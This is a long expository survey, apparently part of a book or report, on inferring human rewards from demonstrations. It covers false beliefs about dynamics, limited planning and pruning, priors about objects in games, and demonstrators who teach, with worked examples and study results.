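| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

The ratings suggest that, even without assistance, the players knew what they were trying to do but could not make the craft do it. An observer who assumed that the players' beliefs were correct would have had to explain the crashes as random errors or as a sign that the players did not mind crashing.

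The players also seem to have made the same mistake. For each new participant, the program's estimate came from the unassisted play of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a separate model to the new participant's own play and checked that it matched the estimate. Averaging over more people doesn't remove a mistake they share.

It is less certain that the mistake was a false belief. Nobody could compare the estimated beliefs with the players' actual beliefs. Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that the estimate was accurate, but the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player. Players made 18 actions per minute without assistance and 84 with it. Someone who knew how fast the game was but couldn't react quickly enough might also play as if it were slower.

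Reddy and colleagues mention that people might instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because they find the real ones too complicated. Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting behavior in the same game. It matters when the learner changes the environment or tries to prepare the person for it, because explaining the physics could correct a false belief but would not speed up anyone's reactions.

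### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Calibration tasks take up a person's time, so a learner might prefer to estimate the reward and the beliefs from the same demonstrations. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out this problem with three unknowns: the reward, the dynamics the person believes in, and the real dynamics. Their method, SERD, looks for the combination that makes the demonstrations most likely. For each step of a demonstration, it adds up two terms:

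log P(a|s, reward, believed dynamics) + log P(s′|s,a, real dynamics).

The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the person's action. The second measures how well the real dynamics explain what happened next.

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on grids made from satellite images. A simulated traveler moved as intended with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in forest, so it had to choose between short routes through the forest and longer routes around it. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to get good estimates. It also predicted behavior better when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image.

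Herman and colleagues assumed that the traveler in this experiment knew the true dynamics, so the learner could use the traveler's choices as evidence about the terrain. If a well-informed traveler avoids the forest, the forest is probably hard to cross. The same reasoning would mislead the learner if the traveler were wrong about the forest.

Without that assumption, the learner must infer much more. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in the general problem. In the earlier example of a 100-square grid, a table of the person's beliefs about the dynamics can have 40,000 entries, but the person's behavior supplies only 300 independent numbers. Even a learner that knew the behavior perfectly could not determine most of the entries unless it restricted them in some way.

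*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what happens when a learner fits both the reward and the person's beliefs without such a restriction. To explain an action, the learner raises the estimated reward and also changes the estimated beliefs so that the person appears to expect better results from the action. It then cannot distinguish a person who values the outcome highly from one who is too optimistic about reaching it. For example, someone who walks across thin ice may badly want what is on the other side, or may think the ice is thick.

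Reddy and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but they found that not knowing the rewards usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. When they tested reward recovery, a version of SERD that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than estimating the beliefs first on tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring both a person's reward and their way of behaving is generally impossible without further assumptions.

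Even so, a learner can avoid extreme conclusions by allowing for a false belief, provided it considers the right one. In the blue-tile example, suppose it assigns a 10% chance to the person expecting a slip, whatever their reward. One detour then gives odds of about 9 to 1 for B, instead of 55 to 1. Three detours by the same person give about 10 to 1, instead of 170,000 to 1, because a lasting false belief would explain all three. The learner still favors the wrong hypothesis, but a single well-chosen demonstration could reverse that conclusion.

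Sometimes false or incomplete beliefs about the environment produce behavior that no reward can explain, which might alert the learner to a problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, whose biases affected how it treated ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The researchers generated 100 drives and fitted a standard model to them by adjusting the rewards, the discount rate and two kinds of randomness, but even the best fit failed to capture the driver's behavior. In the blue-tile example, however, the wrong reward explains the detour perfectly, so a good fit doesn't prove that the person's beliefs were correct.

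### Beliefs that change with practice

The methods above treat a person's beliefs as fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system but still find it hard to control. The assumption is less reasonable for someone still learning how a new environment works.

Suppose the person in the blue-tile example takes the detour three times, then finds out that the tiles are safe and starts to cross them. If the learner assumes that the person's beliefs were always correct, each crossing favors A by about 400 to 1. The first crossing reduces the odds for B from 170,000 to 1 to about 430 to 1, and the second makes them roughly even. The learner clearly favors A, the true answer, only after the third crossing. A learner given the time of the belief change would ignore the detours and favor A by about 400 to 1 after one crossing.

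Someone who always takes the detour never steps on the tiles, so they will not discover on their own that the tiles are safe. Someone who wrongly thinks that something is safe is more likely to learn the truth, because they will try it. More practice in the same environment may therefore correct overconfidence but leave a mistaken fear in place.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, developed a way to estimate how a person's beliefs change. If θₜ stands for the person's beliefs at time t, their next beliefs depend on where they started and on everything they have done and seen since:

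θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, the states and actions so far, the new state).

The researchers train a neural network to represent f without assuming that people learn by any particular rule. They fit the network to make the person's actions as likely as possible if the person acts almost optimally on their current beliefs at each moment. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic.

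Tian and colleagues first tested this on simulated people whose beliefs they knew. As the network got better at predicting actions, it also got better at predicting beliefs. They then ran a study in which participants guided a robot arm to four goals in a diamond pattern by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers altered the software to bias the arm's movements in one direction. They trained the network on data from 12 people and tested it with 10 others.

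In the test, each participant used the arm both with and without a teaching program. The program combined its own commands with the participant's, and chose its commands to bring the participant's beliefs closer to the truth. At first it made the bias easier to notice by exaggerating it. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with the program than without it (p = 0.001). Without the program, participants kept weaving around the correct path.

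The participants did not notice the difference, and in a survey they reported no significant improvement with the teaching program in either their performance or their understanding of the robot. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, with three attempts of about a minute each, were too short for people to notice. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to rely on people to report when they have understood a new environment.

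The study shows that a program can help people control an unfamiliar robot, but it did not test whether modeling their learning leads to better estimates of an unknown reward, because the participants' goals were known throughout. All the participants had a technical background. The network also represented an average learner, so it could misrepresent someone who learns in an unusual way.

The network can also wrongly attribute other errors to false beliefs. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person has a bias such as short-sighted planning, the network will adjust its estimate of their beliefs to compensate. If someone took the detour only because its first few steps looked easier, the network could infer that they were afraid of slipping on the tiles.

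## Limited planning and rules of thumb in new tasks

People can know exactly how an environment works and still choose a poor path, because finding the best one takes too much thought. A chess player knows the rules but cannot follow every line of play. With about 30 possible moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 810,000 sequences. Explaining the rules again would not help, because the player has no false beliefs about them.

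A simple model of this limit is depth-limited search, in which a person works out what will happen for h steps and then stops:

Qₕ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here Vₕ(s) is the highest value of Qₕ(s,a) among the available actions, and V₀ is the value the person assumes for everything beyond the last planned step. In the simplest version V₀ is zero, so a reward more than h steps away has no effect on the choice. This person uses the true dynamics T, unlike someone with a false belief, but stops planning too early.

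### A reward beyond the horizon

Suppose a person stands at a fork in a maze. One path leads to a reward of 2, two steps away, and the other to a reward of 10, six steps away. The person can take only one reward, walking costs nothing, and they don't discount later rewards. If they look only four steps ahead, they see a choice between 2 and nothing, so they take the 2. A learner that assumes full planning and perfect choices infers that the person values the far reward at less than 2.

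The learner can create this error by redesigning the maze. Suppose a new wall lengthens the path to the far reward from four steps to six. The table shows how likely three people are to go to the near reward in each maze when β = 1.

| Person | Far reward four steps away | Far reward six steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fully, values the far reward at 10 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Looks four steps ahead, values the far reward at 10 | 0.03% | 88% |
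| Plans fully, values the far reward at 0 | 88% | 88% |

In the shorter maze, the person with limited planning behaves just like a full planner who wants the far reward, but in the longer maze they behave just like someone who doesn't want it at all. A learner that assumes full planning would treat one trip to the near reward as evidence, by about 2,600 to 1, that the far reward is worth 0 rather than 10.

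When walking takes effort, a learner may lengthen a path to test how much the person wants what is at the end. The longer detour in the blue-tile example had a similar purpose, and it would also fail if the person didn't look far enough ahead to see where it led. A learner can also lengthen a path by accident, by adding a wall meant to test something else.

Observing the person in both mazes may not reveal the problem, because a learner that doesn't know the discount factor γ can explain both choices by assuming the person is impatient. Any γ between about 0.45 and 0.67 makes a reward of 10 worth waiting for at four steps but not at six. The learner could test this explanation by removing the near reward. An impatient person would still walk to the far reward because it is the only one left, but a person who looks only four steps ahead would see no reason to go either way.

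### Pruning after a loss

People search some lines of play less deeply than others. Pruning means dropping a branch of the search before reaching its end. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people prune branches that contain a large loss. In their task, 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move had a fixed payoff, which was a gain of 20 or 140 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. Participants had two to eight moves per round to earn as much as they could, so they faced up to 256 possible sequences.

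Confusion about where the keys led is unlikely to explain the results. Before the main part began, participants had to reach a given box in a set number of moves in 9 out of 10 attempts. Huys and colleagues also discarded the first 24 rounds with money and analyzed only the next 24.

A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of the participants' choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, included one probability that a person would stop searching after a large loss and another for stopping after any other move. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

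Pruning did not reduce earnings for the group that could lose 140, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. For the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes required taking the loss to reach a gain of 140. These participants missed out on money by pruning, yet Huys and colleagues found no sign that they pruned less. Participants could accept an early loss in a three-move problem, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

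A learner could mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a person rejects a path with a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 because they stop thinking at the loss and value the path at −100. A learner that assumes they considered the whole path would have to count the loss as 240 to reach the same value. Huys and colleagues tested this alternative and found that participants did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after accounting for this.

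The model's general account of stopping also shows why limited planning is easy to confuse with impatience. If a person planning ahead has a 20% chance of stopping after each move, each further move multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.8, as a discount factor would.

The participants also seemed to follow a rule of thumb about which boxes were good. Moving from box 6 to box 1 lost them 20 but usually gave access to the gain of 140. When they had only one move left, they could not reach that gain, and the other key would have earned them 20. They still moved to box 1 about 40% of the time. A learner might infer that they liked box 1 for its own sake.

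People in the study still pruned after a good deal of training. The analysis left out the earliest rounds, so it does not show whether people prune more when a task is new to them.

### First attempts at a new game

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied first attempts directly in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 new games based on it. The games varied in board size, the number of pieces a player could place in a turn and the winning condition. No one played the same game twice.

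Collins and colleagues compared the players' 9,892 moves with three models. The first looked one step ahead and scored each move by how much it helped the player's own lines and blocked the opponent's. The second searched about five steps ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way. The third moved at random. On average, the one-step model gave the players' actual moves about 1.7 times the probability the five-step model did, and about twice the probability the random model did. The one-step model was also the largest component of the best mixture of models for 37 of the 41 games.

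The five-step model looks further ahead than the one-step model and also scores positions differently, so depth may account for only part of the gap. Late in a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, models that looked further ahead fit about as well as the one-step model. The one-step model was less successful for tic-tac-toe, which most people know, and for some games in which completing a line meant losing.

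The five-step model is based on earlier work with experienced players of four-in-a-row. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that this simple-looking game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions on its four-by-nine board. According to *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, a cognitive model describes people's moves in the game well, both in the laboratory and online.

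The one-step figure for first-time players and the five-step figure for practiced players come from different people playing different games, so they don't show how quickly any one person's planning deepens with practice. The first-time figure is probably more relevant to a learner that designs environments, because a demonstrator in a maze they have never seen is in much the same position as a player in their first game. The demonstrator may even be worse off, since all the new games resembled ones that most people have played.

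A one-step planner still plays sensibly because the scoring rule replaces V₀ in the formula. In a maze, a similar rule might be to reduce the straight-line distance to the reward. This works in open space but fails when the only path to the reward first leads away from it. A learner that moves walls to tell its hypotheses apart may well create such a path.

### Simplified maps and the cost of thinking

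People also save effort by leaving parts of a problem out. In the theory of value-guided construal, a person first chooses which details to consider, then plans as if the rest did not exist. The chosen details are called a construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes the choice as a balance of costs and benefits, which in words is

value of a construal = the reward its plan would really earn − the effort of keeping it in mind.

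A driver who wants to overtake needs to consider the car in front and any car in the passing lane, because ignoring the second car could cause a crash. A parked car across the road may not be worth the effort of considering.

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested the theory in its title with people planning routes through mazes. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the theory predicted which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall. The study measured attention and memory, not how well an observer could infer a reward. It left open how people learn what to leave out of their representations and how time pressure affects that choice.

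Planning with a simplified map would lead to the same kind of error as planning with a short horizon. Suppose the learner puts a small bonus in a side corridor to test whether the person wants it. The person planned the main route without considering the corridor, and walks past it. They could point to the corridor if asked, so they have no false belief about it, but a learner that assumes they considered every route will infer that they don't want the bonus.

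Some psychologists argue that such shortcuts are sensible. In this view, called resource rationality, people think further only when they expect the improvement to be worth the extra effort. Their errors would then be partly predictable, because a learner could use a problem's difficulty and stakes to estimate how far the person would plan.

There is good evidence that people adjust their effort. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that needed between one and eight steps of planning. The study compared their initial plans, up to the point where they first turned back, with planning programs that searched to different depths. At all eight levels, the program that was most often the best match searched exactly as deep as the problem required. If this held in the maze with the fork, people would look six steps ahead and find the reward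 of 10. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* connects the time chess players spend on a move with how much the extra thought is worth. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* successfully predicted which intermediate goals people choose by assuming they choose ones that make planning easier.

The pruning experiment is evidence against a simple version of this view, because people who lost money by pruning pruned as much as people who lost nothing by it. The first-time players are harder to classify. Collins and colleagues regard looking one step ahead as a good use of limited effort. Their one-step model ran about 700 times faster than the five-step model, and its evaluations of the games still tracked optimal play fairly well. But if both shallow and deep planning can be sensible, a learner can't predict which one a person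 will use without estimates of how much effort thinking takes for that person and how much they expect to gain from it.

That expectation is least reliable in a new environment. At the fork, looking two steps further would earn the person another 8 points, but they can only find this out by looking. In a familiar maze, experience can teach someone when more thought helps. The predictability of human planning may therefore help a learner most in environments similar to those where someone has already measured it.

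### Expectations about objects

People starting an unfamiliar video game assume that keys open doors, ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous, rather than considering every possible action. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players depend on these assumptions. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, then made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure and the same shortest solution. In one further version, they changed how the player climbs ladders.

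Each version had 120 players, who knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. The table shows the averages.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
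| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the misleading background, but every platform looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players' paths were almost random, and so many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. A demonstrator who had been told the rules would probably have less trouble. These players had to discover what the game was about, so their mistakes came from not knowing the rules as well as from poor planning.

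A learner that assumed the players knew the rules could misread their behavior. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The others couldn't tell which block was the key, but a learner could infer from their early visits to the door that they didn't care about the key. Much of this behavior was exploration, which Ramachandran and Amir exclude from their inference method.

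The learner could not foresee any of this from the regret formula, because changing only the pictures leaves regret the same. Dubey and colleagues found that new pictures in a simpler game increased the time people needed from one minute to two. A program trained by reinforcement learning needed about 4 million actions with either set of pictures.

Each participant completed only one version, once, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of longer practice. It does show some learning within a game. When the background looked like platforms and ladders, players were slow until they worked out which patterns they could stand on or climb, and then they sped up. When every platform looked different, what they learned about one did not help with the next, and they kept exploring slowly until near the end.

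### Inferring goals from imperfect plans

A learner can try to avoid these errors by modeling the human as an imperfect planner, an approach called inverse planning with a bounded planner.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the idea to false beliefs and temptation. In their model, a delay of d steps multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how strongly the person prefers immediate rewards. This hyperbolic discounting can make someone change their mind as a reward gets closer. For example, a person who sets out for a vegetarian cafe may go into a donut shop they pass on the way. The learner estimates k together with the person's preferences, their beliefs and whether they foresee their own temptation.

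In one test, a simulated person ate donuts twice and went to the vegetarian cafe once. A model that didn't include temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The judges were almost evenly split, and agreement with them doesn't prove that the answer is right. The method also assumes that the person can plan all the way to the end, so it corrects for an inconsistent preference for immediate rewards but not for planning that stops too early.

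Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled the search itself. Their simulated person has a limited budget η, the number of situations they can consider before acting, which varies at random from one plan to the next. They explore promising situations first. The probability of exploring situation s on the way to goal g is

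P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s,g)]/τ),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s,g) is a rule-of-thumb estimate of the remaining distance, and τ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the person carries out the partial plan they have found, then plans again. The learner keeps a collection of guesses about the person's goal and plan, and gives more weight to those that match each new action.

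This model can explain how a person makes their own goal impossible to reach. In a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, each key works only once. Someone who wants the red gem may use a key on the first door to it without realizing they will need more keys for the next door. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), 18 people saw such a case and recognized the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A Boltzmann-rational model's inference shifted toward the yellow gem because it was now the only one within reach. That model assumes people plan fully but sometimes slip, so it could not explain why someone who wanted the red gem would waste a key.

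Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their bounded-planner method on simulated paths through the same puzzle. A quarter of the way along, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the complete paths in advance. Three-quarters of the way along, their method was still at 74%, but the IRL version had risen to 80%. Without the paths in advance, the IRL method did no better than guessing among the three gems, mainly because its calculation did not finish.

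Five people also provided 30 paths each for a small test of the method on real behavior. Three-quarters of the way along a path, the method's top choice was correct for 79% of the gem puzzles and 73% of the puzzles in which people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. This is encouraging, although five people are too few to represent the variety of ways people plan.

Alanqary and colleagues also modeled people who temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one or carry out an action by accident. Their model's correlation with the judgments of people watching simulated mistakes was 0.87 for the gem puzzles and 0.86 for the block puzzles. In the block puzzles, though, the Boltzmann-rational model also matched people's judgments well when the simulated person had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these planning errors looked like random slips because they took only one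 or two actions to undo. A bounded planner is more useful when one poor decision has lasting effects.

Both methods require a good deal of prior knowledge. The learner must know the rules of the environment and have a short list of possible goals, such as three gems or five words. It infers which goal the person has, not how much they value it, so it could not tell whether the far reward at the fork is worth 3 or 10. It must also know roughly which rule of thumb guides the person's search. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simulated people who used a cruder rule than the learner assumed, accuracy on the block puzzles fell from 87% to 43%, partly because the behavior became more random. When the simulated people used a better rule than assumed, accuracy on the gem puzzles rose from 73% to 90%.

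Planning can also improve while the learner is watching. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. They consider people whose average regret shrinks toward zero, and people whose behavior approaches the Boltzmann-rational formula with the correct values. In each case, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or prove that no guarantee is possible. A person who stops at four steps on every visit to the fork fits neither description, because they lose the same 8 points each time.

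## Demonstrators who teach instead of simply acting

People sometimes take a longer path on purpose to teach. Someone showing a child how to tie her shoes works slowly, exaggerates the movements and repeats the important ones. Similarly, a demonstrator in a maze who knows that a learner is trying to work out what the demonstrator wants may take a detour, walk in circles over one kind of tile, or visit squares unnecessarily.

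The Boltzmann-rational model assumes a literal demonstrator, who acts only to obtain reward. A pedagogic demonstrator also acts to inform an observer about the reward, and may take a detour to do so. This demonstrator knows the shorter path and could take it, so the detour is not a planning error or a sign of a false belief.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a model of teaching on top of the usual model of choice. It starts with someone who simply does the task. The probability that this person takes path j under reward R is P_doing(j|R), which follows the Boltzmann-rational formula. An observer who expects such a person uses Bayes' rule to work out P_observing(R|j), the probability of each reward given the path. The teacher anticipates this and favors paths that would lead the observer to the right answer:

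P_showing(j|R) ∝ P_observing(R|j)^α.

α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative paths. Similarly, 2, 18 and 202 are more informative examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. A random draw is equally likely to produce either set, but the second suggests that "even" means "two".

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, people moved around a grid with three possible goals after a practice block in which they had to find the reward themselves. The researchers then told the Do group where the reward was and paid them a bonus for reaching it. They asked the Show group to show a partner where the reward was and paid them based on how well the partner did after seeing their moves.

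Someone heading for the upper right goal could go up first or right first. Both routes were the same length, but a person who went right first seemed to be heading for the lower right goal. The model predicted that teachers would choose the clearer route to two of the goals. For each of these goals, Show participants took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for Do participants. Show participants also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

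The second experiment was about teaching which colors were safe. White tiles were worth 0 points and reaching the yellow goal was worth 10. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practiced with all eight. Both groups then learned which colors were safe and earned two cents per point. The Show participants also learned that another person would watch their moves and apply the information on a different grid, and that this person's points would increase their own bonus.

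The Do participants took efficient routes. The Show participants wandered over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colors met. The table shows averages for the 58 people with complete data.

| Behavior | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on colored tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
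| Number of times a square was revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The groups earned about the same from their own moves, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

The instruction to inform someone accounts for the Show participants' detours and loops. They knew the task as well as the Do participants did, because both groups had the same practice before the researchers divided them. The experiments don't show that people teach more in unfamiliar environments, because the researchers did not vary familiarity. An unfamiliar maze might make people feel they should explain more, or it might take up the attention they need for teaching. Teaching matters for designed environments mainly because the demonstrators usually know why someone is watching them.

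### Paying to teach

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) returned to the colored-tile experiment with a fuller model, in which the demonstrator plans for an action's effects on both the world and an observer's beliefs. They fitted both this model and one without the observer to each participant. Adding the observer did not significantly improve the fit for the Do group (p = 0.15), but it greatly improved the fit for the Show group. This is evidence that the Show participants were not simply acting more randomly.

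In a new experiment, demonstrators could lose points by teaching. Eighty people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next square. Strong jumpers worked three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. All participants knew which kind they had. Those in the Show group would also win or lose 50 points depending on whether a partner watching them could tell which kind it was.

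The Show participants made about 0.7 more jumps per round. Their jumps were also more likely to risk landing on a red tile. Even when such a jump fails, it can inform the partner, because someone who tries to jump over a red tile presumably expects the jumper to work. Ho and colleagues' model predicted these jumps only when its demonstrator assumed that the observer would reason about intentions in this way.

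The demonstrations helped other people, and most of the benefit came from the demonstrations themselves rather than from any special way of interpreting them. When new participants watched the colored-tile paths, those who saw a Show path had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a tile correctly. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. With the jumper tiles, seeing a Show demonstration more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and telling observers about the demonstrator's intention made no detectable difference.

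### How a helpful detour becomes a false reward

A learner that assumes a literal demonstrator can still learn from a teacher, but what it learns depends on which rewards it considers. Suppose a detour over an orange tile takes two extra steps, each of which reduces the total reward by 1, and the demonstrator takes it to show that the tile is harmless. The table shows how likely a literal demonstrator would be to take the detour if β = 1.

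| Reward for the orange tile | Value of the detour relative to the direct path | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (dangerous) | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0 (harmless) | −2 | 12% |
| 4 (liked) | +2 | 88% |

If the learner considers only the first two rewards, the detour favors "harmless" by almost 7 to 1, as the teacher intended. If it also allows for people liking the tile, the detour favors "liked" over "harmless" by about 7 to 1. Three such detours raise those odds to about 400 to 1.

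In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues gave their participants' paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which generally recovered the true reward better from Show paths than from Do paths. This encouraging result shows less than it seems to, because the outcome depends on which rewards the learner considers, and they did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. The algorithm could therefore learn from a loop that a tile was safe, but not that the person enjoyed walking on it.

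The risky jumps could cause a different error. A learner that already knows how well the jumpers work doesn't need the lesson. If it treats the jump as an ordinary action, it may infer that the person doesn't much mind landing on a red tile.

### The case for expecting a teacher

If people teach, a learner that expects to be taught can get more from each demonstration. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning from a person as a two-player game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if the robot were not there, and the paper proves that this is generally not the human's best strategy.

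In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If they ignore the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Making one of each gives the person a higher total whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

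This works even if the robot does not expect to be taught, because a robot running ordinary IRL would also interpret one of each as a sign of indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behavior when they want a robot to understand them. In a navigation example, the expert path went to the place with the highest reward, and the robot learned little about other places. An instructive path visited both high-reward places and gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards.

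Later simulations support this advantage. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games. In its solutions to larger problems, the modeled human taught, and the robot obtained more reward for the human by interpreting the human's behavior as teaching.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained one program to teach and another to learn. In their example, a green and a red block lie close together, a blue block lies farther away, and the teacher's goal is to get the blue and green blocks close together. Moving the blue block would bring it close to both others, and the learner couldn't tell which one was meant, so a good teacher moves the green block instead.

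The teaching program received an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from the path it had taken. The learning program received a similar reward for its own paths, which trained it to recognize goals. In a simulated task with three blocks and 35 goals, this pair learned faster than a pair without the extra rewards, especially when there were few demonstrations. But no people took part, and both programs used the same method to infer goals. A person may have a different idea of which demonstrations will be informative to the learner.

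### Which mistake is worse

A learner often cannot tell whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ a literal robot, which responds in the best way to H₀. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who teaches R₀, and R₁ a pedagogic robot, which responds in the best way to H₁. If U(H,R) is the payoff the two share, then

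U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁).

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with that person.
2. H₁ teaches R₀ at least as well as H₀ does, so replacing H₁ with H₀ cannot help.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with that person.

The second and fourth payoffs are for the two mismatches. So whatever the task, the robot does at least as well when it takes a teacher literally as when it treats a literal person as a teacher. This holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as they do at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would.

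In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose that both people avoid the grass if it is forbidden, and that the robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of one half. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal still assigns a probability of one third to the grass being allowed, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain that it is forbidden.

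Now suppose crossing the grass gains the robot 5 if it is allowed and loses 2 if it is forbidden. A one-third chance that it is allowed is enough to make crossing worthwhile, so the literal robot always crosses. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did.

| Person | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.5 |
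| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.25 |

The payoffs follow the order in the theorem. Wrongly assuming that a literal person is teaching leads to the worst outcome, but the robot gets only 0.25 less than it would have with the correct assumption about the same person. Wrongly assuming that a pedagogic person is literal loses it 1. If more than a fifth of people teach, the pedagogic robot therefore does better on average in this example. The theorem supports the literal assumption for a designer who wants to avoid the worst case, but a designer who cares about the average also needs to know what proportion of people teach.

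### Results with real demonstrators

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment. Each robot started with equal belief in the eight reward functions, updated after every move and guessed the most probable one. The pedagogic robot assumed that people added a bonus to their ordinary reward:

κ × (the increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward).

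Here κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the settings from a 2018 study by Ho and others, who had chosen them to match these participants' behavior.

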